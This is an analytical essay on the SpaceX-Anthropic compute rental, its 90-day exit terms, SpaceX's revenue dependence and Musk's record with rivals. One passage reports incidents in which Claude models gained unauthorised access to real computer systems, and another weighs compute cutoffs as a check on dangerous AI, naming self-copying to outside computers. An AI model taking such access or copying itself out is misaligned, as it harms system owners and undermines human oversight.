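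The OpenAI trial revealed private emails, text messages and diary entries that showed what people had been thinking. Accounts of the Anthropic rental are based mainly on Musk's public posts, company announcements and the opinions of outside analysts. Messages from April about the negotiations would probably settle whether the meeting could have stopped the deal.

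## What the contracts allow each company to do

After an initial period, either company can end the rental for any reason with 90 days' notice. When Musk made his promise on 9 July 2026, SpaceX probably could not have used this right to remove Anthropic before the start of November. The companies have since agreed new terms, and the earliest possible exit is now in April 2027.

The agreements are not public. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June that it had no duty to file them, so outsiders have to rely on Musk's posts and the two companies' summaries for investors. These accounts agree on the 90 days but not on how soon either company could first give notice.

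### From Colossus 1 to $3.1 billion a month

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), a newsletter that analyzes companies' securities filings, reported in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that the first agreements were signed on 3 May. Anthropic announced the rental three days later in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. It said it would have all of Colossus 1 within the month and that the extra capacity would go to Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. It gave no price, length or exit terms.

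The terms appeared on 20 May in SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the relevant passage. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Anthropic had announced only Colossus 1, but SpaceX now included part of Colossus II as well, so Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described an expanded deal. The $45 billion is 36 months at the full rate.

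SpaceX added two details on 1 June in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The capacity was about 325,000 GPUs, almost 50% more than the 220,000 Anthropic had announced, and the right to give 90 days' notice began only "after the initial three-month period".

In the same passage, SpaceX said that Anthropic would keep ownership of its content, AI models and related data. If the rental ended, SpaceX would get its computers back but would gain no right to use Claude.

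SpaceX also told investors that the arrangement still permitted "reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives if needed in the future". This most likely meant that SpaceX could give notice and then use the chips for Grok or another project. If it meant SpaceX could take chips back in the middle of the rental, Anthropic would have much less protection than a 90-day notice period would provide. But SpaceX added that it had enough capacity for both its own models and its obligations to Anthropic, so it did not expect to need the chips soon.

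Musk could therefore use the same 90 days' notice to free chips for Grok or to damage a competitor, and he would not have to tell Anthropic why. If SpaceX gave notice next year and said it needed the chips, outsiders could not easily tell whether he had broken his July promise.

SpaceX does not seem to have written the exit clause specifically for Anthropic. On 5 June it signed a similar contract with Google, which agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs. According to Cape Fear Advisors, either SpaceX or Google may give 90 days' notice to end that contract after 31 December 2026. In August, SpaceX told shareholders that its cloud agreements generally work this way.

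Google got one protection that SpaceX did not mention in its summary of the Anthropic agreements. If SpaceX failed to deliver the promised chips by 30 September, Google could cancel after another month, or take fewer chips and pay proportionally less.

Google's price works out to about $8,400 per GPU per month, while Anthropic's original price was about $3,850. The two companies may be renting different generations of chips, so the gap doesn't prove that Anthropic got a bargain. But it does suggest that SpaceX could also use the exit clause to negotiate. Once the initial period is over, SpaceX can threaten to give notice unless Anthropic agrees to a higher rent, without ever cutting it off.

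The rental grew through the summer and autumn. In late September, Reuters saw documents for Anthropic's share sale that listed a maximum cost of $84.5 billion and the same 90-day notice period for ending the agreement, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). A month later, the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion.

That higher figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes its terms and compares them with SpaceX's filings. Anthropic wrote that it had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX's AI business between May and October. It expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which it thought would happen in December. This is almost two and a half times the monthly rate that SpaceX disclosed in the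 spring.

The new terms also postponed the first date for giving notice. The initial period ends in January 2027 under one agreement and in March 2027 under another. After an agreement's initial period, either party may cancel it on 90 days' written notice. Anthropic kept these dates when it amended its registration statement on 2 November, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

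SpaceX and Anthropic have the same right to exit, from the same dates. SpaceX's right is the one that matters for Musk's promise, but press reports in October tended to describe the exit as Anthropic's option. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, noted that Anthropic could leave from 2027, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic成SpaceX最大单一客户* (2026) mentioned only Anthropic's right to cancel. This emphasis made sense because both articles were about the risk to SpaceX.

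### Musk's "180-day lease"

On 28 May, between SpaceX's first filing and its amendment, Musk explained the length of the rental in a series of posts on X. The length matters to investors because, as Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* pointed out, SpaceX might receive $15 billion a year for three years, or far less over a much shorter time.

Musk wrote that "SpaceX has not committed to leasing Colossus for years". He described the agreement as a 180-day lease that either company can cancel thereafter with 90 days' notice. He also said the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's", and that SpaceX might need the computers back "if compute gets super tight".

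Four days later, SpaceX described an initial period of three months, not 180 days. The two statements would be consistent if Musk was counting the shortest time the rental could last, since three months followed by 90 days' notice makes about 180 days, or 182 if the count starts on 3 May. Musk did not explain how he got the number.

The word "thereafter" in Musk's post doesn't fit this reading. Taken literally, it means that neither side could give notice until 180 days had passed, so the rental would last at least 270 days. SpaceX's wording deserves more weight, because a company can be sued over false statements in a registration statement and its lawyers check the text for that reason, whereas Musk was summarising a contract in a social media post.

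SpaceX's wording also changed. Its 20 May filing mentioned no initial period, so as written, either side could have given notice at once. Musk was already talking about a fixed minimum on 28 May, so SpaceX probably left the initial period out of its first summary. The companies are less likely to have negotiated a new one in the 12 days between the filings.

Even the June wording is ambiguous. The more natural reading of "After the initial three-month period, the agreements may be terminated" is that a company has to wait three months before it can give notice. It could also mean that a company may give notice during those three months and leave as soon as they are over, but then the shortest possible rental would be about three months, which makes Musk's 180 days hard to explain.

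The difference affects how much Anthropic was committed to pay. In early June, Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic owed at most $3.8 billion, or three months' rent, assuming it could give notice from the day it signed. That estimate leaves out the initial period. If neither side could leave before November, Anthropic owed four months at the full rate, or $5 billion, plus the reduced fees for May and June. SpaceX did not disclose those fees, but the total must have been below $7.5 billion, about a sixth of the sum in the headlines.

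### The earliest possible exits

The table shows the dates calculated for each version of the terms. Those in the first three rows are based on the assumption that the agreements began on 3 May 2026 and that one company wanted to leave as soon as possible after Musk's promise on 9 July. For the October terms, Anthropic gave only the months in which the initial periods end, so the table shows a range for each date.

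| Terms | First day for notice | Earliest end of the rental |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's wording of 20 May: 90 days' notice, no initial period | 9 July 2026 | 7 October 2026 |
| SpaceX's wording of 1 June: three months, then 90 days' notice | 3 August 2026 | 1 November 2026 |
| Musk's wording of 28 May, taken literally: 180 days, then 90 days' notice | 30 October 2026 | 28 January 2027 |
| October terms, initial period ending in January 2027 | 1 to 31 January 2027 | 1 April to 1 May 2027 |
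| October terms, initial period ending in March 2027 | 1 to 31 March 2027 | 30 May to 29 June 2027 |

The wording of 1 June is the best guide to the terms in force on 9 July, because SpaceX repeated it in its final prospectus on 12 June, less than four weeks before Musk's reply. If the three months started only when SpaceX delivered the computers later in May, the earliest exit would move from 1 November to nearer the end of that month. The date could also change if the companies had already amended the agreements by 9 July, which is possible because Anthropic said only that it made the changes between May and October.

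Under these terms, the earliest Musk could have ended the rental by giving notice was 115 days after his promise. Even if he had set out on the afternoon of his promise to kill Anthropic by ending the rental, as the user on X had imagined, Anthropic would have had almost four months to look for other computers. To act faster, SpaceX would have had to break the contract or use a right it had not described to investors.

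Anthropic did not need Musk's goodwill for the first four months, because the contract already ruled out a sudden cutoff. His promise offered further assurance only for the time after that. SpaceX had told the SEC that either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences", so once the notice had run out, Anthropic could not have claimed compensation simply because SpaceX had ended the contract.

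Anthropic's position in early December is much the same. Neither company can give notice yet, and Anthropic can count on all the capacity until at least 1 April, almost four months away. The early April and late May dates that Cape Fear Advisors gave are the earliest in each range.

Because the two dates differ, SpaceX also cannot take all the capacity back at once for now. If it gave notice at the first opportunity in January, Anthropic would lose the capacity under one agreement in the spring and could keep the rest for at least another month. From the end of March, SpaceX could give notice under both agreements on the same day. Anthropic could then be sure of its capacity for only the next 90 days at any time, unless the companies postponed the dates again.

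Whether 90 days' notice is enough depends mostly on how much computing Anthropic would have to replace. In the spring it rented about 325,000 GPUs, and by December it expected to pay two and a half times as much. The notice period stayed the same while the rental grew, so a cutoff next year would be much harder to handle than one last November.

The option to exit is useful to Anthropic too. It told investors that comparable computing power costs significantly more under short-term commitments than under its multi-year contracts, and that it plans to replace the expensive capacity as its own long-term sites open. Anthropic may well give notice first.

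### Why "up to $120.5 billion" is a ceiling

Anthropic would pay the full $120.5 billion only if SpaceX delivered all the capacity and both companies let the agreements run into 2029. Either company can stop the payments long before then, and the amount Anthropic must pay is much smaller.

If SpaceX delivers everything by the start of December and Anthropic leaves on the earliest dates in the table, Anthropic would pay the full $3.1 billion a month from December through March, or $12.4 billion. In April and May it would pay only for the agreement still running. The cost of those two months is unclear because Anthropic gave the $3.1 billion as a combined figure, but it must be less than $6.2 billion. The firm commitment from December onward is therefore between $12.4 billion and $18.6 billion, or roughly a tenth to a sixth of the ceiling. If the initial periods end late in January and March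 instead, the commitment rises by up to another month's rent.

The ceiling is also higher than the spring terms suggest. At the full new rate of $3.1 billion a month, the 30 months from December 2026 through May 2029, the end date SpaceX gave in the spring, would cost $93 billion. Adding May through November 2026 at the same rate, which Anthropic was certainly not paying in May, would bring the total to $114.7 billion, still below the ceiling.

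Either the agreements now run beyond May 2029, or Anthropic has set the maximum higher than it expects to spend. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that payments would reach the maximum between late July and early December 2029, depending on what Anthropic paid while the capacity was growing. Those dates fit Anthropic's statement that the terms extend "into 2029". An end date later in 2029 is the simpler explanation, but the companies have not published one.

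From July to September, SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid about $1.68 billion a month, still well short of the planned rate. Monthly payments had to nearly double by December to match Anthropic's forecast.

The totals are less firm than some reports have suggested. IT之家 wrote that under the spring terms Anthropic would have to pay SpaceX at least $42.5 billion, not counting May and June, but the same article described the 90 days' notice that would let the companies end the deal. IBTimes UK more carefully called the $120.5 billion a spending ceiling that the companies could reduce or cancel under certain conditions.

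### Whether SpaceX can reclaim the computers over harm

In May, Musk claimed that SpaceX could take its computers back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune said that such a right, if enforceable, would give him powerful leverage over one of the three leading AI developers, but that it was unclear whether the contract contained it.

It is still unclear whether the contracts include such a right. SpaceX did not mention one when it summarised the agreements on 20 May and 1 June, and there is none in the terms that Cape Fear Advisors quoted from Anthropic's October filing. This is only weak evidence that the right does not exist, because summaries leave things out. SpaceX apparently omitted the three-month initial period from its first summary, though investors would surely have wanted to know about it.

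Musk may have been describing an ordinary contract term in grand language. Companies that rent out computers commonly forbid illegal or harmful uses and keep the right to suspend customers who break the rules. The agreements could well include such a term even if neither company thought it worth mentioning to investors. It would probably cover uses such as cyberattacks and be much narrower than a right to judge what is good for humanity.

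He may also have meant only that he would give notice if he came to think Claude dangerous. He would not need a special clause for that, since SpaceX can leave for any reason or none after the initial period. A separate right to act over harm would change Anthropic's position only if SpaceX could use it during the initial period or to switch off the computers in less than 90 days.

A supplier's right to cut off computing power would have to take effect immediately to work as a safety measure. If a model were actively doing serious damage, a supplier that had to wait three months would be of little help. But such a right would also remove the protection that the contract gave Anthropic in July, because a faster cutoff is also more useful against a competitor.

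Musk did not name anyone outside SpaceX who would decide whether Anthropic's AI had caused harm. If SpaceX decides, Musk in effect decides, because he is its chief executive and chairman, and SpaceX told investors that he would be able to elect a majority of its board. Anthropic could go to court if it thought SpaceX had acted without grounds, but it would need the computers long before a court reached a final judgment.

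The standard is just as open to interpretation. "Harm humanity" could mean a catastrophe that threatens everyone, or any serious injury to some people. Musk wrote of actions by the AI, which might leave out cases where a person uses Claude to do harm. He also did not say whether the harm must already have happened. Someone who fears that AI could wipe out humanity would presumably want to act beforehand, but that decision would depend on a forecast, and experts' forecasts differ widely.

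An event that summer gives some idea of where the line might lie. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The AI itself had wronged the systems' owners, though it would be a stretch to say it had harmed humanity. SpaceX did not take its computers back, and by October it had agreed to supply far more. Either Musk's threshold for reclaiming the computers is higher than this, or he had no right to reclaim them, or he chose to keep the rental income.

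### Whether a competitor should hold the switch

There is a good argument for letting suppliers of computing power act as a check on dangerous AI. Models cannot run without chips, and the company that owns the data center can cut the power even if the developer refuses to act or has lost control of its model. Developers are under pressure to keep selling and may explain away warning signs that an outsider would take seriously. Suppliers also know which customers control very large numbers of chips, which a government may learn only later.

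An ordinary supplier has a reason to use this power sparingly, because cutting off a customer loses it rent and makes other customers wonder whether they are next. If a company with no AI models of its own gave up billions of dollars because it thought a model was dangerous, people would be right to take the warning seriously.

SpaceX would also lose rent, but it could use the chips for Grok, and some Anthropic customers suddenly short of Claude might switch to Grok. A false alarm would therefore cost SpaceX less than it would cost a supplier that did not compete with Anthropic, and SpaceX might even profit from it. Outsiders would find it hard to believe a warning from SpaceX even if it were true, which weakens the check in the situation it is meant for.

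Musk's changing opinion of Anthropic adds to the problem. In February he was calling its models evil, and if he had held the right to cut off its computing power then, he could have claimed grounds to do so. His opinion changed after he met Anthropic's staff and while SpaceX was arranging to rent the company a data center, not after anyone published new evidence about the models' safety.

A supplier also sees only part of what its customer is doing. It can measure how much electricity the chips use and how much data goes in and out, but it would not normally read the customer's work. SpaceX might well learn of a dangerous incident from Anthropic's own reports, as everyone else did in July. Anthropic would then have a reason to publish less about such incidents, because a competitor could punish it for them, and the public would know less about the risks.

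A cutoff by SpaceX alone also wouldn't reliably stop a dangerous model. Anthropic runs Claude on other suppliers' computers too, so it could move the model there and drop less important work. Ordinary subscribers would be the most certain to notice, since Anthropic said it was renting Colossus 1 for them. Shutting a model down completely would require all the suppliers to act together, or a government to order the developer to withdraw it.

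The US government showed in June that it could do this quickly. When it put Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, Anthropic withdrew both models, regardless of whose computers they ran on. The reasons for the government's decision are still disputed, so a government's judgment can also be hard to check, but at least the government was not selling a rival model.

The companies could make a right to cut off computing power over harm much safer by writing it down in detail. They could list the events that would trigger it, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, and have an independent evaluator confirm that one had occurred. SpaceX could agree to pause the computers until the problem was fixed and not to use them for Grok in the meantime. It would then gain little from a false accusation but could still act in an emergency.

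Even then, the check would apply only to Anthropic. SpaceX owns the data centers where it trains Grok, so no other company could reclaim them if Grok turned out to be the dangerous model.

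## The view that SpaceX's income secures the promise

One reason to believe Musk's promise requires no trust in Musk. SpaceX earns so much from Anthropic, on this view, that a cutoff would be bad business. The argument has three premises:

1. SpaceX gets a large share of its revenue from Anthropic.
2. By cutting Anthropic off, SpaceX would lose that revenue and frighten its other tenants.
3. SpaceX will not do something that costs it so much.

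SpaceX's accounts support the claim about its revenue. It is much less certain that SpaceX would lose the money for long, because it could rent the same chips to someone else. Its own lawyers made that point in June.

### How much SpaceX earns from Anthropic

SpaceX's quarterly reports list a buyer of computing power as Customer B, without naming Anthropic. This customer supplied about $1.5 billion, or 19.5% of revenue, in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it supplied about $5 billion, or 34.5% of revenue of about $14.6 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

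Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person to identify Customer B as Anthropic, but the amounts fit. Anthropic told investors that it had bought $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments in the third quarter. Cape Fear Advisors noticed the match but did not treat it as proof.

Only one other customer supplied more than a tenth of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. In *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光*, 杨 puts its share at 16.6% and suggests it may be several US government agencies counted as one customer. If so, Anthropic now pays SpaceX about twice as much as the government does.

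The rent has also changed SpaceX's profits. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that AI revenue nearly tripled in the third quarter to $7.6 billion, overtaking Starlink, the company's satellite internet service. The AI business made its first profit that quarter, after an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the previous one (SiliconANGLE). Customer B's payments grew by about $3.5 billion between the two quarters, about 70% of the growth in AI revenue. Without Customer B, the AI business would have taken in about $2.6 billion in the third quarter, less than the $3.8 billion it spent in the second.

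Some reports exaggerate the dependence. Udinmwen put the rent from Anthropic and Google at more than half of SpaceX's revenue, but their combined share must have been below 45% in the third quarter, since Google's was under a tenth. The whole AI business, including Grok and the programming tool Cursor, made up 52% of revenue. The claim may become true in December, when Anthropic expects to start paying the full $3.1 billion a month. If the rest of SpaceX's business stays at its third-quarter level, Anthropic will supply about 43% of revenue, and Anthropic and Google together about 56%.

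Musk has also set a target that would be hard to meet without Anthropic. He wants SpaceX's revenue to reach an annual pace of $100 billion by the end of 2026, or about $8.3 billion a month. Anthropic's rent would be 37% of that.

### How other tenants might react

SpaceX's other large tenant is Google, which has owed $920 million a month since October. The start-up Reflection AI agreed in June to pay $150 million a month through 2029 for part of Colossus II, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026). Over the summer, SpaceX also discussed renting capacity to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

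Google competes with SpaceXAI much as Anthropic does, so if SpaceX cut off a paying customer to help Grok, Google would have good reason to wonder whether it was next. Google and Reflection can each leave on 90 days' notice. Together they pay $1.07 billion a month, about a third of Anthropic's full rent.

SpaceX could lose more on its contracts with future tenants. A company like Microsoft might insist on a long minimum term or ask for a lower price to make up for the risk.

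If SpaceX suddenly cut Anthropic off in breach of contract, it would alarm every other customer. If it gave the agreed notice, it would only be using a right that Google and Reflection had accepted in their own contracts. During a shortage of computing power, they might also have nowhere better to go. The fear of losing other customers is therefore a good reason to expect Musk to give proper notice, but a weaker reason to expect him to keep Anthropic.

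### What SpaceX's lawyers told the SEC

SEC staff reviewing SpaceX's registration statement asked on 29 May whether the company had considered filing its agreement with Anthropic. Companies can usually keep ordinary business contracts private, but must file one if their business is "substantially dependent" on it. SpaceX's lawyers answered on 1 June that the Anthropic agreements did not meet this test.

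Cape Fear Advisors quotes the lawyers as arguing that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because advanced AI computing was in short supply, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. The lawyers also argued that a contract either side could leave on 90 days' notice was "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement".

Few people arguing about Musk's promise on 9 July could have known this. The SEC did not release the letters until 13 July, according to *Post-mortem*, an analysis of the SEC's review of SpaceX (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026).

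The lawyers had a motive to play down the dependence, since SpaceX would otherwise have had to publish the agreements. Their argument about the notice period is also poor economics, because a company can depend heavily on a customer who is free to leave, and that freedom makes the dependence more dangerous.

The argument about finding other customers is better. Google signed its contract four days after the letter, and Reflection signed one later that month. SpaceX also accounts cautiously for how long its customers will stay. The cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter would bring in roughly $80 billion if they all ran their full term, but SiliconANGLE reports only $14.1 billion in contracted sales. SpaceX most likely counted only the months before either side could leave.

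But the lawyers were describing a much smaller rental. Even then, Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year, when SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 had been $18.7 billion. Cape Fear Advisors took this as a sign that SpaceX depended on the contract. To replace the $3.1 billion a month now planned, SpaceX would need more than three new tenants paying as much as Google, or about 20 paying as much as Reflection, so "easily", which was fair for the market in June, would be an exaggeration now.

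Using the computers for Grok might not be easy either. Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, reports that SpaceX had planned to train its best models on three data center sites at once. Colossus 1 was more than 10 miles from the other two, and data took too long to travel between them, a problem made worse by its ageing network equipment. Chips constantly exchange results during a large training run, so a slow connection leaves them idle.

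Colossus 1 may therefore be worth more to a tenant than to SpaceXAI. That is probably not true of Colossus II, where SpaceXAI trains Grok. If Musk wanted chips back, he would have more use for the ones Anthropic rents there than for those at Colossus 1.

### What a cutoff would cost SpaceX

The cost depends on how long the chips stand idle and what the next tenant pays. The table's figures hold if Anthropic was paying the full $3.1 billion a month and would otherwise have stayed for at least two more years. A new tenant who paid 20% less would bring in $2.48 billion a month, so SpaceX would lose $0.62 billion a month during the new rental.

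| Months the chips stand idle | Rent lost while idle | Total lost after one year, new tenant pays 20% less | Total lost after two years, new tenant pays 20% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $7.4 billion | $14.9 billion |
| One | $3.1 billion | $9.9 billion | $17.4 billion |
| Three | $9.3 billion | $14.9 billion | $22.3 billion |
| Six | $18.6 billion | $22.3 billion | $29.8 billion |

If the new tenant paid the same as Anthropic, SpaceX would lose only the rent in the second column. Most of that rent would be lost profit, because SpaceX would save some electricity while the chips were idle but would still bear the cost of the chips and buildings.

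One idle month costs as much as five months of the 20% discount. Over the first year, the length of the gap matters most, because the loss more than doubles if the gap lasts six months instead of one. Over two years, the discount matters about as much as the length of the gap, because it costs nearly as much as five idle months.

The price also determines whether SpaceX loses anything in the long run. If the next tenant paid 20% more than Anthropic, SpaceX would recover the income lost during three idle months after 15 months of the new rental, and would be better off from then on. A higher price is plausible, since Google agreed to pay more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic did in the spring, although Google's chips may be newer.

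Six idle months looks too pessimistic for an orderly exit, because Anthropic would keep paying during the 90 days' notice and SpaceX could use that time to find new customers. It might still not fill all the capacity at once. If it leased three-quarters immediately at the old price and the rest stood idle for six months, it would lose about $4.7 billion. A sudden cutoff would cost SpaceX much more, because the chips would already be idle when it started looking for customers.

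SpaceX could survive even the worst case in the table. It had about $100 billion in cash in August and had raised another $25 billion by selling bonds, according to Fortune (2026). Much of that money is meant for new construction, but six idle months would use less than a fifth of the cash. Shareholders would still notice the loss, because even three idle months would cost $9.3 billion, more than the entire AI business took in during the third quarter.

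Musk has argued that SpaceX doesn't depend on income from renting out AI computing power. Stanciuc reported that Musk said in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies with no substantial revenue apart from AI data centers, and that he pointed to Starlink and rocket launches as SpaceX's advantage. This should reassure lenders more than Anthropic, because a company with other income can better afford to lose a customer.

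SpaceX might hope to recover the rent by winning Anthropic's customers for Grok. But Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, or $5.7 billion a month, so Grok would have to win more than half of that business to bring in $3.1 billion a month. Many customers would go to OpenAI or Google instead, and Anthropic would keep others by running Claude elsewhere.

If SpaceX could rent the chips to a new tenant for 20% less than Anthropic pays, Grok would need to win only about 11% of Anthropic's revenue to cover the shortfall, though SpaceX would need other chips to serve those customers. Cutting Anthropic off to make money therefore makes little sense unless another tenant is ready to rent the chips.

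### Whether Grok could earn more from the chips

In November, several reports described how Musk was weighing the rentals against his own company's AI work. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times article based on three people familiar with the matter. According to the article, Musk told staff that the money each chip earned mattered more than benchmark scores. He warned that AI companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting the chips out.

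He also told engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offence, according to Udinmwen. Any engineer who wants chips for an experiment now has to consider what a tenant would pay for them.

SpaceX laid off about 60 people, most of the team behind its image and video tool Grok Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Musk also reportedly renamed the AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026).

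These reports are good evidence that income is guiding Musk's decisions for now. SpaceX earns far more from Anthropic's use of the chips than from Grok's. The whole AI business apart from Customer B, including Cursor and the other tenants, brought in less than $0.9 billion a month in the third quarter. The comparison is rough because Grok and Anthropic use different numbers of chips, but the gap is very large.

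The name of the group chat suggests that Musk isn't happy about this, since he probably wouldn't taunt his engineers with it if he were content to rent out chips. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, calls it a paradox that Musk's AI businesses earn so much by supporting the competitors they want to beat. If Musk sees the rentals as what a company does when it is losing, he may want the chips back once he thinks Grok can win.

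If Grok could earn more per chip than Anthropic pays, Musk would make money by ending the rental, and his own rule would favour taking the chips back. But Grok would need many more paying customers, and a better model does not automatically bring them. In early September Grok 4.6 tied for the best score outside Anthropic on the Intelligence Index, and by late October SpaceX had agreed to rent Anthropic even more capacity. A moderately stronger Grok evidently did not change Musk's mind.

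A training run, by contrast, earns nothing until the model is finished. If Musk took all of Anthropic's chips for a three-month run, he would give up $9.3 billion in rent. That is a high price for one model, but SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for the maker of Cursor. Musk might think the run worth the money if he believed it would put Grok ahead for good. The income argument is weakest for training because it assumes that he would not give up guaranteed rent for a chance of winning.

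Musk could also cut off only part of Anthropic's computing power. That capacity is divided between at least two agreements, so SpaceX could end one and keep the rent from the other. SpaceX would lose less money that way, and Musk could more plausibly say that he had not hurt Anthropic badly.

### If chips become scarcer

Musk said in May that SpaceX might need the computers back in a shortage, but that it would not leave Anthropic hanging and would give it "a reasonable off-ramp", according to Parameter. His July promise was similar, but the May statement shows more clearly that he was considering an orderly exit.

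A chip shortage is a real possibility. Cape Fear Advisors notes that SpaceX warned investors it needed significantly more AI chips than it could then get. In a shortage, SpaceX would lose less by removing Anthropic, because the chips would be more valuable for Grok and SpaceX would find new tenants faster and at better prices.

But Anthropic would pay more in a shortage too, so SpaceX could profit by raising the rent without having to find new tenants. According to Stocktwits, Musk has said that the deal might end or might be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price. If he cares mainly about income, a much higher rent is more likely than a cutoff.

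Musk predicted in October that most of the 200 or more neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI computers, would fail or merge. If they fail because they can't borrow, their customers will need other suppliers, and SpaceX could replace Anthropic more easily. If lenders are holding back because they doubt that demand for AI computing will last, SpaceX could have trouble finding customers for its data centers and would need Anthropic more.

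This makes income a weak protection when Anthropic most needs one. When chips are plentiful, SpaceX can hardly afford to lose Anthropic, but Anthropic has little need of the promise because it can find computing power elsewhere. In a severe shortage, a cutoff would harm Anthropic the most and SpaceX the least.

The rent will also protect Anthropic less if SpaceX expects to lose it anyway. Cape Fear Advisors thinks the SpaceX rental is the first that Anthropic would give up as its own long-term capacity opens. If Musk came to agree next year, he would risk only the last few months' rent by giving notice first.

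## The view that Musk's record with rivals supports the promise

Musk cited his past treatment of competitors to support his promise not to cut Anthropic off in a harmful way. That record supports him best where SpaceX sold a service to a competitor under contract, and least at Twitter, the social network he bought in October 2022 and renamed X, where he could change the rules overnight. He also didn't mention cutting off OpenAI, a case that looks a lot like Anthropic's.

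### Tesla's patents

In *All Our Patent Are Belong To You* (June 2014), Musk announced that Tesla would not start patent lawsuits against anyone who wanted to use its technology "in good faith". He did not say what good faith meant. A few months later, when a reporter asked about a licensing process, he made the offer sound unconditional, answering, "You just use them" (Techdirt's *Elon Musk Clarifies That Tesla's Patents Really Are Free* (2015)).

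The formal terms that Tesla publishes are much narrower. A company loses its protection if it has done any of the following, or helped someone else to do it:

- enforced any intellectual property right against Tesla
- enforced a patent against anyone else over electric-vehicle technology
- challenged one of Tesla's patents
- sold an imitation of a Tesla product.

A carmaker with valuable patents of its own would therefore give up a lot by using Tesla's free ones, because it could no longer enforce its patents against Tesla, or its electric-vehicle patents against anyone.

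Tesla calls the pledge irrevocable and legally binding but says it is not a licence. If a company stops acting in good faith, Tesla can sue it, even over past use. *Biting the Hand That Feeds You* (2016), a law journal note written when "good faith" was still undefined, argued that the pledge was probably not an enforceable contract.

Tesla seems to have gained at least as much from its patent pledge as its competitors did. Wang (2025), in *Patent Pledge and Technological Innovation*, compared patents from 2009 to 2019 and found that later inventions by others became more similar to Tesla's. But the number of inventions that built on Tesla's did not rise significantly, possibly because of the good faith condition. The growing similarity fits Wang's view that Tesla wanted to draw the industry towards its own technology.

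In 2023 Tesla sued Cap-XX, an Australian maker of energy-storage components, for patent infringement. Tesla argued that Cap-XX had lost the protection of Tesla's patent pledge in 2019 by suing Maxwell Technologies, which Tesla had just bought. If that is right, the lawsuit did not break the pledge as Tesla had defined it.

Tesla has kept its promise to competitors for twelve years, but it has given up little by doing so, because two carmakers can use the same invention at once. SpaceXAI cannot use a chip while Anthropic is using it, so Musk gives up something every month that he leaves the computers with Anthropic.

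### The Supercharger network

Musk said Tesla could have made its Superchargers a walled garden, but they were one for about nine years. Tesla opened its first stations in 2012 and didn't let other brands' cars use any until November 2021, when it opened a few in the Netherlands to them.

In the United States, public money helped open Tesla's charging network to other brands. Congress set aside $7.5 billion for chargers in 2021, and companies could get the funds for highway chargers only if drivers of other brands could use them. In February 2023, the White House announced that Tesla would open at least 7,500 chargers by the end of 2024. Ford and General Motors agreed later that year to adopt Tesla's plug.

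Other carmakers' cars became easier to sell, and Tesla gained customers for its chargers. Drivers of other brands generally pay Tesla more for electricity unless they buy a monthly membership. Wang warns that Tesla could exploit its market power if every electric car came to depend on its network.

In April 2024, while several carmakers were still waiting for access to Tesla's charging network, Musk dismissed almost the whole charging team of about 500 people. He said Tesla would keep expanding the network, but more slowly. Tesla rehired some of the team and went ahead with opening the network to other carmakers. Musk wasn't trying to hurt those carmakers, but they had to cope with an abrupt decision at a company they relied on. Anthropic could face the same risk with SpaceX.

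### Launches for competing satellite networks

In March 2022, Russia's space agency had a rocket on the launch pad carrying dozens of satellites for OneWeb, a British satellite internet company. The agency then demanded that the British government sell its stake in OneWeb and that the company rule out military use of its satellites, according to Axios' *OneWeb partners with rival SpaceX after Russia partnership collapses* (2022). OneWeb suspended its Russian launches with only two-thirds of its network in orbit.

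On 21 March 2022, OneWeb, a competitor of SpaceX's Starlink, announced that SpaceX would launch satellites for it (OneWeb, 2022). Musk wrote on Twitter that SpaceX "will do the right thing for OneWeb, even though they are a competitor" (Aviation Week's *SpaceX Steps Up To Help OneWeb Out Of Launch Pinch*). SpaceX flew the first launch that December. It is still working for OneWeb, whose owner Eutelsat expects a Falcon 9 rocket to carry 32 new satellites on or after 6 December 2026, according to Satellifacts' *Eutelsat : coup d'envoi du renouvellement de la constellation OneWeb* (2026).

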